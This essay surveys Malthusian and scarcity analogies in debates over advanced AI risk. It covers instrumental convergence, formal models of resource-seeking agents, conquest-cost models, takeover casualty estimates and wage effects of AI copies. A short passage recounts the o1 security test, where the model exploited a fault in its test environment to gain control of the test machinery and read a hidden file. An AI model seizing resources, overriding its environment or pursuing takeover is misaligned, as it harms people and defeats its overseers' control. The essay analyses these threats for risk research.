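# Malthusian and Scarcity Analogies in the Debate over Advanced AI Risk

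## Malthus's argument and the idea of a dangerous optimiser

Malthusian analogies in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) compare advanced AI systems to populations that outgrow their supplies. People who warn about advanced AI compare a powerful system to a consumer with an unlimited appetite, or its many copies to a population that multiplies until it has used up its resources. People who find these warnings overblown point to the failed forecasts of mass famine that writers such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich made in the 1960s and 1970s, and they expect the forecasts about AI to fail too. Both sides draw on an argument that the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus published in 1798.

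### The argument of 1798

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* against people who expected reason to perfect society, and he named two of them in his subtitle. William Godwin, an English political philosopher, had conjectured that sexual passion might one day die out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had written a sketch of human progress that looked forward to public funds for the old and the widowed, greater equality, and human lifespans with no definable limit. Malthus said he wished for such improvements too, but he saw an obstacle that he thought nobody had shown how to overcome.

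Malthus started from two premises, that people need food and that the "passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it has always been. He then compared how fast population and food could grow. The population of the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, had doubled in twenty-five years, and he took this as the rate at which an unchecked population grows. He allowed that Britain might raise its food output every twenty-five years by as much as it then produced, though he thought this was far more than farmers could achieve. He put Britain's population at seven million and assumed it had just enough food for that number.

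| Years from the start | People, if nothing checks their growth (millions) | People the food can support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

After a century, 77 million people would have nothing to eat. Malthus did not expect Britain ever to hold 112 million people with so little food. He thought something had to stop the population from outgrowing the food supply, and every check he could find was a form of misery, such as hunger and early death, or of vice, which included war. He argued that equality would not help, because a society that guaranteed every family a comfortable living would soon have more families.

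Condorcet had foreseen that population might outgrow the food supply, but he placed the problem in a very distant age and suggested that people would by then have shed the superstitions that stood in the way of limiting births. Malthus found this suggestion immoral and passed over it quickly, which in hindsight was a mistake, since birth control did a good deal to defeat his forecast. He mainly disputed the date, arguing that population had pressed on the food supply throughout history, in a repeating cycle. Suppose that food for seven million people has to feed seven and a half or eight million. Wages fall, food prices rise, and people put off marriage. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to plough new land, the food supply catches up, labourers live tolerably again, and marriages resume.

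That cycle has lasted better than the two ratios because it does not depend on food growing by equal steps. It requires only that people have more surviving children when they are better off, and that each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Economists later built the standard Malthusian model on those two ideas.

### The model

Write Y for total output, A for the level of technology, T for land and L for population, and assume that everyone works. Then

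Y = A·T^α·L^(1−α)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters in production. Dividing by L gives income per head:

y = Y/L = A·(T/L)^α

With land fixed, income per head falls as the population grows. Now let s be the subsistence income, meaning the income at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. Above s, births exceed deaths and L rises, which pushes y down. Below s, the reverse happens. The population therefore settles where y = s, and solving for L gives

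L* = T·(A/s)^(1/α)

This is the Malthusian equilibrium, the state in which population has grown until average income is only enough for people to replace themselves.

With α = 1/2, T = 100, A = 2 and s = 1, the equilibrium population is 100 × 2², or 400. Output is also 400, so income per person is 1. If an invention doubles A to 4, the same 400 people immediately produce 800, and income per person doubles to 2. Births now exceed deaths, so the population grows. By the time it reaches 900, output is 1,200 and income per person has fallen to about 1.33. Growth ends at 1,600 people, four times the original population, when output is 1,600 and income per person is back to 1.

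If workers receive only what the last worker adds to output, their wage is (1 − α) times average output, and landowners take the rest as rent. When the wage, rather than average output, has to equal s, the equilibrium population is smaller, but doubling A still multiplies the population by four.

The word "subsistence" misleads many readers, because subsistence income can be well above the edge of starvation. As Gregory Clark explains in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), it depends only on how birth and death rates respond to income. English farm labourers earned the equivalent of about eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine in 1650, though two pounds would have kept a man fit for work. Clark counts both as subsistence because the population was stable at both dates. In this model, technology determines the size of the population but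 not its living standards, which depend on births and deaths. Plague, war and bad sanitation therefore raise the income of the survivors, and better hygiene lowers it.

### What the model needs, and where it holds

Malthus's argument holds only if production depends on some resource in fixed supply, reproduction responds to income, and technical progress is slow enough for births to catch up with it.

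England before 1600 fits Malthus's argument rather well. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares real wages with population from 1250 onwards. Between 1300 and 1450, a period of frequent plagues, the population halved and wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. The paper estimates that productivity did not grow before 1600.

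*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) adds evidence from comparisons between countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Societies with better land or more advanced technology had denser populations, but the effect on income per head was not distinguishable from zero. Dense populations may also produce more inventions, so Ashraf and Galor needed a source of technological difference that population could not have caused. They used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory, which influenced how early its people took up farming. The population result is firmer than the income result, because income figures for such remote dates are rough. Clark complains that the best-known figures assume that better technology must have meant better living.

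The equilibrium may arrive slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes in England raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. If growth kept up its initial pace, the population in the worked example would take roughly 240 to 470 years to quadruple, and it would take longer if growth slowed as income fell, as the model predicts. A society could therefore live well above subsistence for centuries without contradicting the model. English wages may have been high in 1400 because the population was still recovering slowly from the plague, whereas Clark sees an equilibrium at a higher subsistence income.

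The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises if history runs for long enough, but argues that in practice an invasion, a plague or a new technique usually arrived before a society reached its ceiling. He also doubts that food per head measures how well people lived. A Roman town dweller with a tiled roof, decent pottery and water from an aqueduct might eat no more than a villager in a mud hut and still live better. These arguments count against the strong claim that no invention before 1800 did ordinary people lasting good, but they are compatible with the weaker claim, which Devereaux accepts, that population growth often put pressure on wages.

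After 1800 all three conditions stopped holding in the industrial countries. Steam power made the supply of energy less dependent on land, and Bouscasse and colleagues find that land's importance in production fell rapidly. Productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800, and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Higher incomes also stopped leading to more births. As societies grew richer, death rates fell and birth rates later followed, a change known as the demographic transition, and wealthier people came to have fewer children. Devereaux observes that Malthus was writing near the beginning of that transition in Britain, when deaths had begun to fall but births had not, and that he mistook a temporary burst of population growth for a permanent law.

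### What an optimiser is

People who fear advanced AI usually fear an optimiser rather than a population. An optimiser is a system that searches for actions that bring about a particular outcome and carries them out. A chess computer that moves its own pieces is one example. It examines possible sequences of moves, selects one that improves its chance of winning, and plays it. It is harmless because all its actions are moves on a board. A system with the same structure that could also write software, spend money and direct machinery would be dangerous if it were capable enough and its goal left out something people depend on, whether or not anybody intended harm.

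According to the risk argument, advanced AI is likely to become an optimiser that takes resources people need. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

A growing population and an optimiser of this kind may both spread over a territory and consume its resources, but they do so for different reasons. A population expands because its members reproduce, and its growth is a by-product of their many separate acts. Couples in Malthus's England did not marry in order to increase the country's population. An optimiser expands because its search has identified expansion as a way to reach its goal, and a single system could do so without reproducing.

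The two expansions also end for different reasons. Scarcity halts a Malthusian population because hungry people have fewer surviving children. The equation for L* has a definite answer because growth stops at some income s. An optimiser need not have such a threshold. It treats a shortage as an obstacle to plan around, and stops acquiring resources only when more of them would no longer bring its goal closer or when somebody prevents it.

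Malthus held that plants and animals multiply by instinct alone, while a man thinking of marriage asks whether he can feed a family, and often waits. Foresight restrains the growth of a human population, but it would help an optimiser get more resources if its goal called for them. So the fact that people chose smaller families as they grew richer is weak evidence about what an optimiser would do. Those parents had other things they wanted, whereas a system with a single goal would have nothing else to pursue unless its designers had given it something.

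A system can be both an optimiser and a replicator, meaning something that makes copies of itself which inherit its traits. An AI might copy itself because more copies would do more work towards its goal, and the copies would then form a population. But a replicator does not need a goal, and a virus, for example, spreads without searching for anything.

### How writers on AI use the comparison

People who describe AI as an unlimited consumer borrow Malthus's idea of scarcity but leave out reproduction. In their version, an optimiser replaces the hungry population, and energy, land and raw materials replace food. Whether the comparison holds depends mostly on the optimiser's goal, because only some goals could use unlimited resources.

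Treating AI copies as a population is much closer to Malthus's argument. An AI copy is one running instance of an AI system, and its operators can multiply copies wherever there is hardware and power. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares the Malthusian age with the age of AI. In the Malthusian age, land was scarce and people were reproducible, so people multiplied until the last worker added only enough output to cover their own subsistence. Korinek argues that once machines can do everything workers do, machines are reproducible too, and human labour loses the scarcity that has kept wages high since the Industrial Revolution. But his simple model of the AI age has no counterpart to land, so output can grow without a bottleneck, the reverse of the situation Malthus described. Anyone who predicts a full Malthusian outcome for AI copies therefore has to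 say what the fixed resource would be.

Other writers apply natural selection to AI. If developers and users produce more systems than the available money and hardware can sustain, the systems that are better at getting both will become more common. These systems could behave as if they wanted resources, even though nobody gave them that goal.

Another group borrows the shape of Malthus's growth curve. His population doubles at regular intervals, while some AI forecasts assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Malthus's own reasoning gives such forecasts little support, because he argued that a limit may exist even if nobody can locate it. Condorcet had inferred from past progress that the human lifespan could lengthen without limit. Malthus replied that breeders of Leicestershire sheep were selecting for small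 heads and legs, and that although nobody could say where the shrinking would stop, the head of such a sheep would never be as small as a rat's.

The sceptics compare people who warn about advanced AI with Malthus's successors, the neo-Malthusians, writers of the twentieth century or later who expect population or consumption to outrun resources. They use the failed famine forecasts as a reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates the probability of a new case. A sceptic can make this argument without any view on whether AI systems optimise or reproduce, because it compares two groups of forecasters.

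## Would an AI that wants resources leave any for people?

The record of the neo-Malthusians bears on how far to trust people who warn about AI, but a reader can also examine the risk argument on its own merits. Assume for now that an advanced AI has goals and acts on them, which some sceptics deny. The argument that scarcity would then bring it into conflict with people has five premises:

1. More resources always serve the AI's goal better, without limit.
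2. Resources are finite.
3. People hold or need some of them.
4. Taking those resources costs the AI less than it gains.
5. The AI does not value people enough to abstain.

If all five premises hold, the AI takes resources that people need. Unlimited appetite plays the same role in this argument as sexual passion did in Malthus's, because it keeps demand rising whatever the supply. Hardly anyone denies that resources are finite or that people need some, but it is less clear how much this matters when the supply is as large as the solar system. The premise that taking things from people requires little effort also assumes that the AI is powerful enough that people cannot easily stop it.

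### Origins of the argument

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates his reasoning with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without a survival instinct, the AI protects itself because its destruction would mean fewer paperclips. It gathers resources because it can turn them into paperclips or into machines that make them. A more worthwhile goal could have the same effect. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search.

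Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in 2008 that an AI that wants resources could endanger people out of indifference. It might neither hate you nor love you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined Omohundro's claim into the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If this is true, an AI would not come to value people merely by becoming more intelligent. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. He argued that it would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats, and that people are certainly a resource and possibly a threat. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague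 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the argument to a wider readership in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### A model of an indifferent agent

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into n regions, each of which is in some state s. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions are available only if the agent commits resources to the region, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. A resource here is anything that widens the agent's choice of actions, so technology counts as well as energy and matter. When the agent has finished, it scores the outcome by adding up the value it places on the final state of each region:

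U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest U.

Suppose people live in region h. The agent is indifferent to h if it values the region the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares examine when an indifferent agent would ignore the region. Their answer uses the concept of a "cheap lunch", a course of action that returns all the resources it uses and yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

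The first theorem is that the agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch in h if the lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the best score the agent could achieve in all the other regions without drawing anything from h. If resources from h would let it score more than u there, then every optimal strategy takes something from h. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from h scores at most u elsewhere, and the score for h itself is the same either way, so the best strategy that takes resources scores higher overall. The third theorem covers an agent that cares about what happens in h. If Δ is the most that changes in h could add to or subtract from its score, the agent still takes resources from h whenever they would raise its score elsewhere above u + Δ.

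Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit and spends one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In a universe with two regions of four bits each, the agent's region might be 0000 and the people's region 1010, a pattern that matters to them and not to the agent. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the people's four bits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s, for a score of 4. It would leave their pattern alone only if it valued the pattern at more than 2.

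An agent's concern for the people's region may not protect them. If the agent also wants 1s in that region, it turns some bits there into 1s and burns nearly all the rest, so the pattern 1010 disappears. In this model, the agent protects people if it values the particular arrangement they value.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. The theorems are useful because they make the conditions explicit, but they prove less than the risk argument needs. They show that an optimal strategy takes something from the region, but the amount might be negligible. The agent takes nearly all of the region's resources only in the universe of bits. The agent also maximises perfectly and scores only the final state of the world, so it has no reason to hurry or to avoid effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model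 therefore has little bearing on which plans a system of limited ability would find.

### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that because resources would help with most goals, an AI would probably pursue them. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this does not follow. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise do worse if it stopped to gather resources on the way.

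Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit. He argues that if intelligence reveals nothing about an AI's desires, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He also assumes that the value the AI places on each way the world could turn out is independent of the value it places on any other. In any single decision, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either of two actions, even if one is to seize a continent and the other is to do nothing.

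A bias appears when one decision leads to another. Suppose one opening move leads to a single outcome and another lets the AI choose among three. If its values for the four outcomes are random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite is among those three. An AI with random desires therefore leans towards moves that keep its options open, and gathering resources often does. But it also leans away from plans that leave much to chance, and plans to gain power usually leave more to chance than modest ones. Discussing one such decision, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, which supports another part of Bostrom's thesis. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rational pursuit of a goal does not require an agent to preserve it.

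These results depend heavily on how Gallow samples the desires. If the values of different outcomes are independent, how much an AI values a world with a thousand paperclips is unrelated to how much it values a world with a thousand and one, and almost no AI in the sample wants more and more of something. The goals that worry Bostrom have more structure. *Instrumental convergence*, an online explanation of the thesis, frames it in terms of goals with a compact description, and many short descriptions amount to producing as much as possible of one thing. Developers do not pick goals at random either, since they train systems to do things customers will pay for.

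Gallow's argument therefore seriously weakens the claim that complete ignorance about an AI's goals should lead us to expect catastrophe, but it does much less to weaken a warning about an AI whose goal is known to be open-ended. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but suspects that the claim may not help us predict much.

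### Goals that a limited amount would satisfy

An AI needs only limited resources if its goal is satiable, meaning that it can be fully achieved with a limited amount. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that a perfect maximiser would want to control everything for many of the goals it might have. Even goals that look compatible can clash. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes would satisfy both, but the two become rivals if either project could fail for lack of energy. Grace makes an exception for goals that are easily satisfied or concern only the near future. A player who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so she sees little commercial reason to train an AI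 that does.

Bostrom had already considered an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it might build ever more computers to check. This argument works for a perfect maximiser with no other goals, but the motive is very weak. If the AI is 99.9999 per cent sure that it has finished, using all the matter in the solar system could raise its chance of success by at most one part in a million. It would stop if it had any concern for people that it valued above that gain, or if the attempt carried a slightly larger risk of destroying the paperclips it already had. A satiable goal does not make an AI perfectly safe, but it greatly reduces the amount of concern or resistance needed to restrain it.

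The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent might "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure this would be safe, because one good enough plan is to build a powerful maximiser and let it do the job. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a lazy AI, which might find that the easiest option is to build another AI that isn't lazy. These arguments show that a satisficer could cause a disaster, but not that it probably would, because many other plans would also be good enough.

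Yudkowsky also argues that if a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks that training AI systems on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious, and he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a computer program and read a hidden file, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found another fault that gave it control over the test's machinery, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the file.

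The incident is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, since o1 had nothing more to gain once it had read the file. Yudkowsky's commercial point is harder to answer, because only one developer has to give one very capable system an open-ended goal, such as increasing profit.

### The sunlight example

Even an AI that wanted unlimited resources might spare the Earth if it had plenty elsewhere. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky answers with an example about sunlight.

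Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (6,400 km)² / (4 × (150,000,000 km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Now suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It could leave a gap for the Earth at a cost of less than a billionth of its income. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. The sum is trivial to Arnault, but that gives him no reason to hand it over.

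Yudkowsky thinks an indifferent AI would take even the last half-billionth of the Sun's output, the share that reaches Earth, because going without it would leave the AI slightly worse off for every purpose it has. Only caring about something on Earth could make up for that loss. That share also amounts to thousands of times the energy human civilisation uses.

An AI that began on Earth would have good reason to use the Sun before it went to other stars, so the existence of those stars doesn't help people. According to *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun as raw material for computers, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and the next star is 4.25 light years away.

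The comparison with Arnault is imperfect because he has given away far more than a half-billionth of his fortune, and because people who want to keep their sunlight are asking for something they already have. Yudkowsky replies that he never meant to deny that Arnault can be generous. Arnault could easily spend 77 dollars, but we cannot tell from his wealth whether he wants to. This is a sound answer to Tipler, but it also means that the example is not independent evidence that an AI would take the sunlight, since it assumes from the start that the AI does not care about people.

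In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares applies the same reasoning to living things. An AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it would have reason to harvest the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it used. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the chemical energy of plants and animals at around 10⁸ joules per square metre of land, about ten days' worth of sunlight. Over the whole land surface, that comes to roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 40 millionths of a second. An AI that already had the Sun would therefore gain some energy from the biosphere, but very little. Soares notes that such an AI could also destroy the biosphere without burning it, since blocking the sunlight would freeze it.

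### Trade, fighting and the cost of power

An AI might get more from people by trading with them than by robbing them. Hall and Waser, two earlier critics of the risk argument, expected powerful AI systems to behave well for the sake of such gains. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would. The principle of comparative advantage says that a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. This doesn't show that an AI would prefer trade to seizure, because the principle compares trade only with not trading.

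Seizing resources can also be hard. Grace says that taking over the universe would probably help her find romance if she could do it without effort, but the plan is laughable because it is so hard. An AI would presumably find it easier than she would, but someone has to show that it would be easy enough to make conquest the best plan. She imagines a highly intelligent system that tries to maximise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. Murdering people never looks like a good strategy for this system because they buy so much.

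Grace also points out that one could rewrite the whole argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue profit, their goals differ from those of people in general, and they can do things no individual can. They cause problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. One can reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or single-minded enough to do so. Grace answers that the risk argument must then include these conditions and show that AI would meet them.

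How much risk an AI would accept depends on how much it values additional resources. Suppose it can keep a tenth of the world's resources by living in peace, or try to seize everything and lose all it has if it fails. If every additional unit serves its goal equally well, it gains on average by fighting whenever its chance of success exceeds one in ten. But if a tenth is enough to achieve its goal in full, it gains nothing by fighting, even if it is certain to win.

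In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018), an economist at the University of Toronto, examines in more detail the resources an AI would use up in conquest. He borrows the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the strong can take from the weak without their consent. An AI stronger than everybody takes everything if it would still have a use for one more unit after owning it all. If it wants less than the total, some remains for people. A paperclip factory today has no use for most of the world's matter, so Gans lets the AI spend part of its resources on learning to make paperclips from other materials.

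He then drops the assumption that the AI begins strong. It starts at strength 0 and pays c(y) to reach strength y, at which point it can take everything that weaker people own. It chooses y to maximise

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral is the amount of resources the AI takes, and c(y) is the amount it uses to become strong enough to take them. If each step up in strength requires fewer resources than the next person owns, all the way up to the strongest person, the AI takes everything. It must also be able to cover each step with what it has already taken, so it needs a way to begin that requires few resources, such as trade or persuasion.

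Suppose everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1, so that f(s) = 1. If c(y) = y²/4, the cost of another step is y/2, which is always less than the gain of 1, so the AI takes everything and has three quarters left after expenses. If c(y) = y², the cost of another step is 2y, which reaches 1 when y is one half, so the AI stops there. It robs the weaker half of the population, keeps a quarter of the world's resources after expenses, and leaves the stronger half alone. Gans's assumptions favour the AI, because people in the jungle economy cannot band together to defend themselves and conquest destroys nothing of value.

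Gans also gives a reason an AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. A paperclip AI that switched on such a specialist would face the same problem as its own builders. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and have a different goal, so it would take all the paperclip AI's resources for its own use, and paperclip production would end. A paperclip AI that understood this would switch on specialists in research, which do not seize anything, but never a specialist in power. It would then have to buy what it needed, and people would be no worse off for its existence.

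The paperclip AI might try to build a specialist AI that wanted only to hand over its gains. Gans doubts that this would work. The specialist would be of no further use once it had finished, but if it saw any chance of needing more power later, it would keep collecting power instead of switching itself off. His argument assumes that even a superintelligent AI could not control an AI stronger than itself.

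Gans concedes that his conclusion fails if an AI can increase its own power while keeping its goal, because it then doesn't need a specialist. In that case his earlier result applies, and the AI takes everything if gaining power takes few enough resources. An AI could also avoid his control problem by copying itself. The problem arises only between agents with different interests, so a more powerful copy that received the AI's goal intact would be no threat to it. His argument is therefore most reassuring if AI systems find it as hard as people do to pass on a goal reliably.

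### A slight preference for people

An AI might also spare people because it values them a little. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it care about everything people value. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares with a guess that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Christiano argues that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh such a small gain.

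He thinks a preference of that size is quite plausible. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people willingly spend much more than that to protect the environment and avoid harming creatures they mostly do not care about. AI systems form their preferences through a messy process, and the civilisation that made them is an obvious thing for them to have preferences about. The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares allows for this, since an agent leaves a region alone when its concern for that region exceeds what it could gain there.

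Christiano's reply does little to refute Soares's main claim, which was about an AI completely indifferent to people. They disagree about how likely complete indifference is and how much good slight concern would do. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling people, but he expects such an AI to keep an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who preserved nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

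The online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky takes up the same worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. An AI that wanted people to get what they wished for might grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. If it kept people apart to prevent this, most of them might still ruin their own lives with careless wishes. These cases give reason to doubt that a little concern for people would lead to a good future for them, but they are weaker evidence that it would fail to keep them alive.

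Soares also argues that a superintelligent AI might kill people even if it had no use for their atoms, because people who had built one such AI could build a second that would rival it. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against this, though a weaker one might find killing people the easiest way to win.

The numbers in this exchange are guesses. Christiano thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50 per cent than to 99. Another participant first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by an AI with bad goals would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

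Christiano worries more that people would die in a war between powerful AI systems than from an AI's complete indifference to them. In such a war, each system would have to grow quickly or seize what people own to survive. Soares does not expect long struggles like this, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead early. If Christiano is right, an AI might destroy the human habitat to save a few days, because a delay that short could determine which system gets the resources, even though it would barely change the total the systems could eventually obtain.

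## AI copies as a population, and what happens to human wages

People could also lose land, energy and food to AI systems through ordinary buying and selling, without a war or a takeover. This argument is the most literal use of Malthus in the debate. If operators can copy an AI worker at will, the number of copies grows as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Growth stops when a copy earns only its running cost, as Malthus's population stopped growing when labourers earned only enough to replace themselves. People who do the same work then have to accept the same pay.

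### Hanson's uploads

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, supposed that engineers would learn to copy a human brain before they knew how to design an intelligent machine. They would scan each small unit of a person's brain, record its state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. Hanson called the result an upload. He compared the process to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

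Copying a trained upload produces a second trained worker at once, with no childhood or schooling, so the upload population can grow as fast as factories make hardware and somebody pays for it. Hanson thought that ordinary people would be fairly safe from Malthusian poverty once the economy could grow faster than they could have babies, but uploads would remove that protection.

He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her savings, her spouse or her job. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. When lawyers' wages are high, the copy can even start in debt for its own hardware and pay off the loan. She and her copies keep accepting such offers until wages fall to the lowest income they think worthwhile. Most lawyers might find that income far too low, but a few who disagree are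 enough to fill the market. The wage for contract law then falls close to the lowest that any capable upload will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of the profession consists of copies of one person.

Wages could stop falling if uploads refused to make copies that would live so poorly, or if wages fell so low that an upload could no longer pay for its hardware and power. Hanson expected that refusals would not stop the fall, because the uploads most willing to live on little would soon outnumber the rest. Refusal may not limit the copying of an ordinary AI system at all, since its operator can copy it without asking.

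The argument also depends on competition among suppliers. Hanson noted that a family of copies might agree to limit its own numbers to keep its price high. A company with the only capable AI system could likewise charge far more than the system costs to run, and human wages would fall only as far as the company's price.

### A ceiling on what people can earn

Suppose an AI copy does an hour of bookkeeping for $1, which covers its power, its hardware and a normal profit, and employers can hire as many copies as they like at that price. Employers will then pay a person no more than $1 for the same work. A person who works half as fast will earn at most 50 cents an hour. Even at $1 an hour, someone who needs $20 a day for food and rent would have to work twenty hours a day.

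If all workers were people, hunger would reduce their number until wages recovered. When AI copies are available, an employer who loses a human bookkeeper hires another copy for $1, so the wage stays the same.

The standard Malthusian model gives the same result. In an example with 100 units of land, a technology level of 2 and α = 1/2, workers earn what the last worker adds to output, and landowners receive the rest. The wage is then 10/√L, where L is the number of workers. A person needs an income of 1, and a copy that does the same work needs 0.1.

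| | People only | People and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Income at which the number of workers stops growing | 1 | 0.1 |
| Workers | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total output | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wage | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total rent on land | 100 | 1,000 |

AI copies make this society ten times as productive and cut the wage to a tenth of what a person needs. People with only their labour to sell cannot live on that wage, while landowners receive ten times as much as before.

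### Wages that fall while the economy grows

Hanson later built a model of the whole economy, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Let L be human labour, M the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people, C ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K all other capital. Output is

Y = A·(L + M)^a·K^b·C^c

As long as intelligent machines are too expensive to build, M is zero and wages rise with output, as they have done since the Industrial Revolution. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors build them until hiring a person costs the same as using a machine. From then on

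wage = P·(i + d)

where P is the price of a machine that does one person's work, i is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which machine prices are falling. An owner has to earn back d as well as interest, because the machine loses value every year.

Hanson chose cautious numbers. He set a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and c at 0.02, and assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, the economy grows at a rate of 4.3 per cent a year without intelligent machines, doubling every sixteen years, and at a rate of 45 per cent a year with them, doubling every eighteen months.

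Prices that halve every two years fall at a rate of about 35 per cent a year. If a machine costs $10,000 and the interest rate is 45 per cent, in line with such rapid growth, the wage is $10,000 × (0.45 + 0.35), or $8,000 a year. Two years later it is $4,000, and after ten years it is $250. The economy is expanding rapidly, but the combined number of human and machine workers grows faster, at 80 per cent a year, so output per worker shrinks.

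In the example with land, wages fell because more and more workers shared a fixed resource. In Hanson's growth model, wages keep falling because computers keep getting cheaper, so wages would level off if computer prices did.

Hanson also considered jobs that only people can do, perhaps because customers enjoy being served by a real person. If such jobs keep a fifth of labour's original weight in production, human wages rise with output and the economy still doubles every 27 months. Korinek's candidates for such jobs include therapists, childminders, footballers, ballerinas and priests. He suspects that many of these jobs would dwindle as machines improved and younger customers grew used to them.

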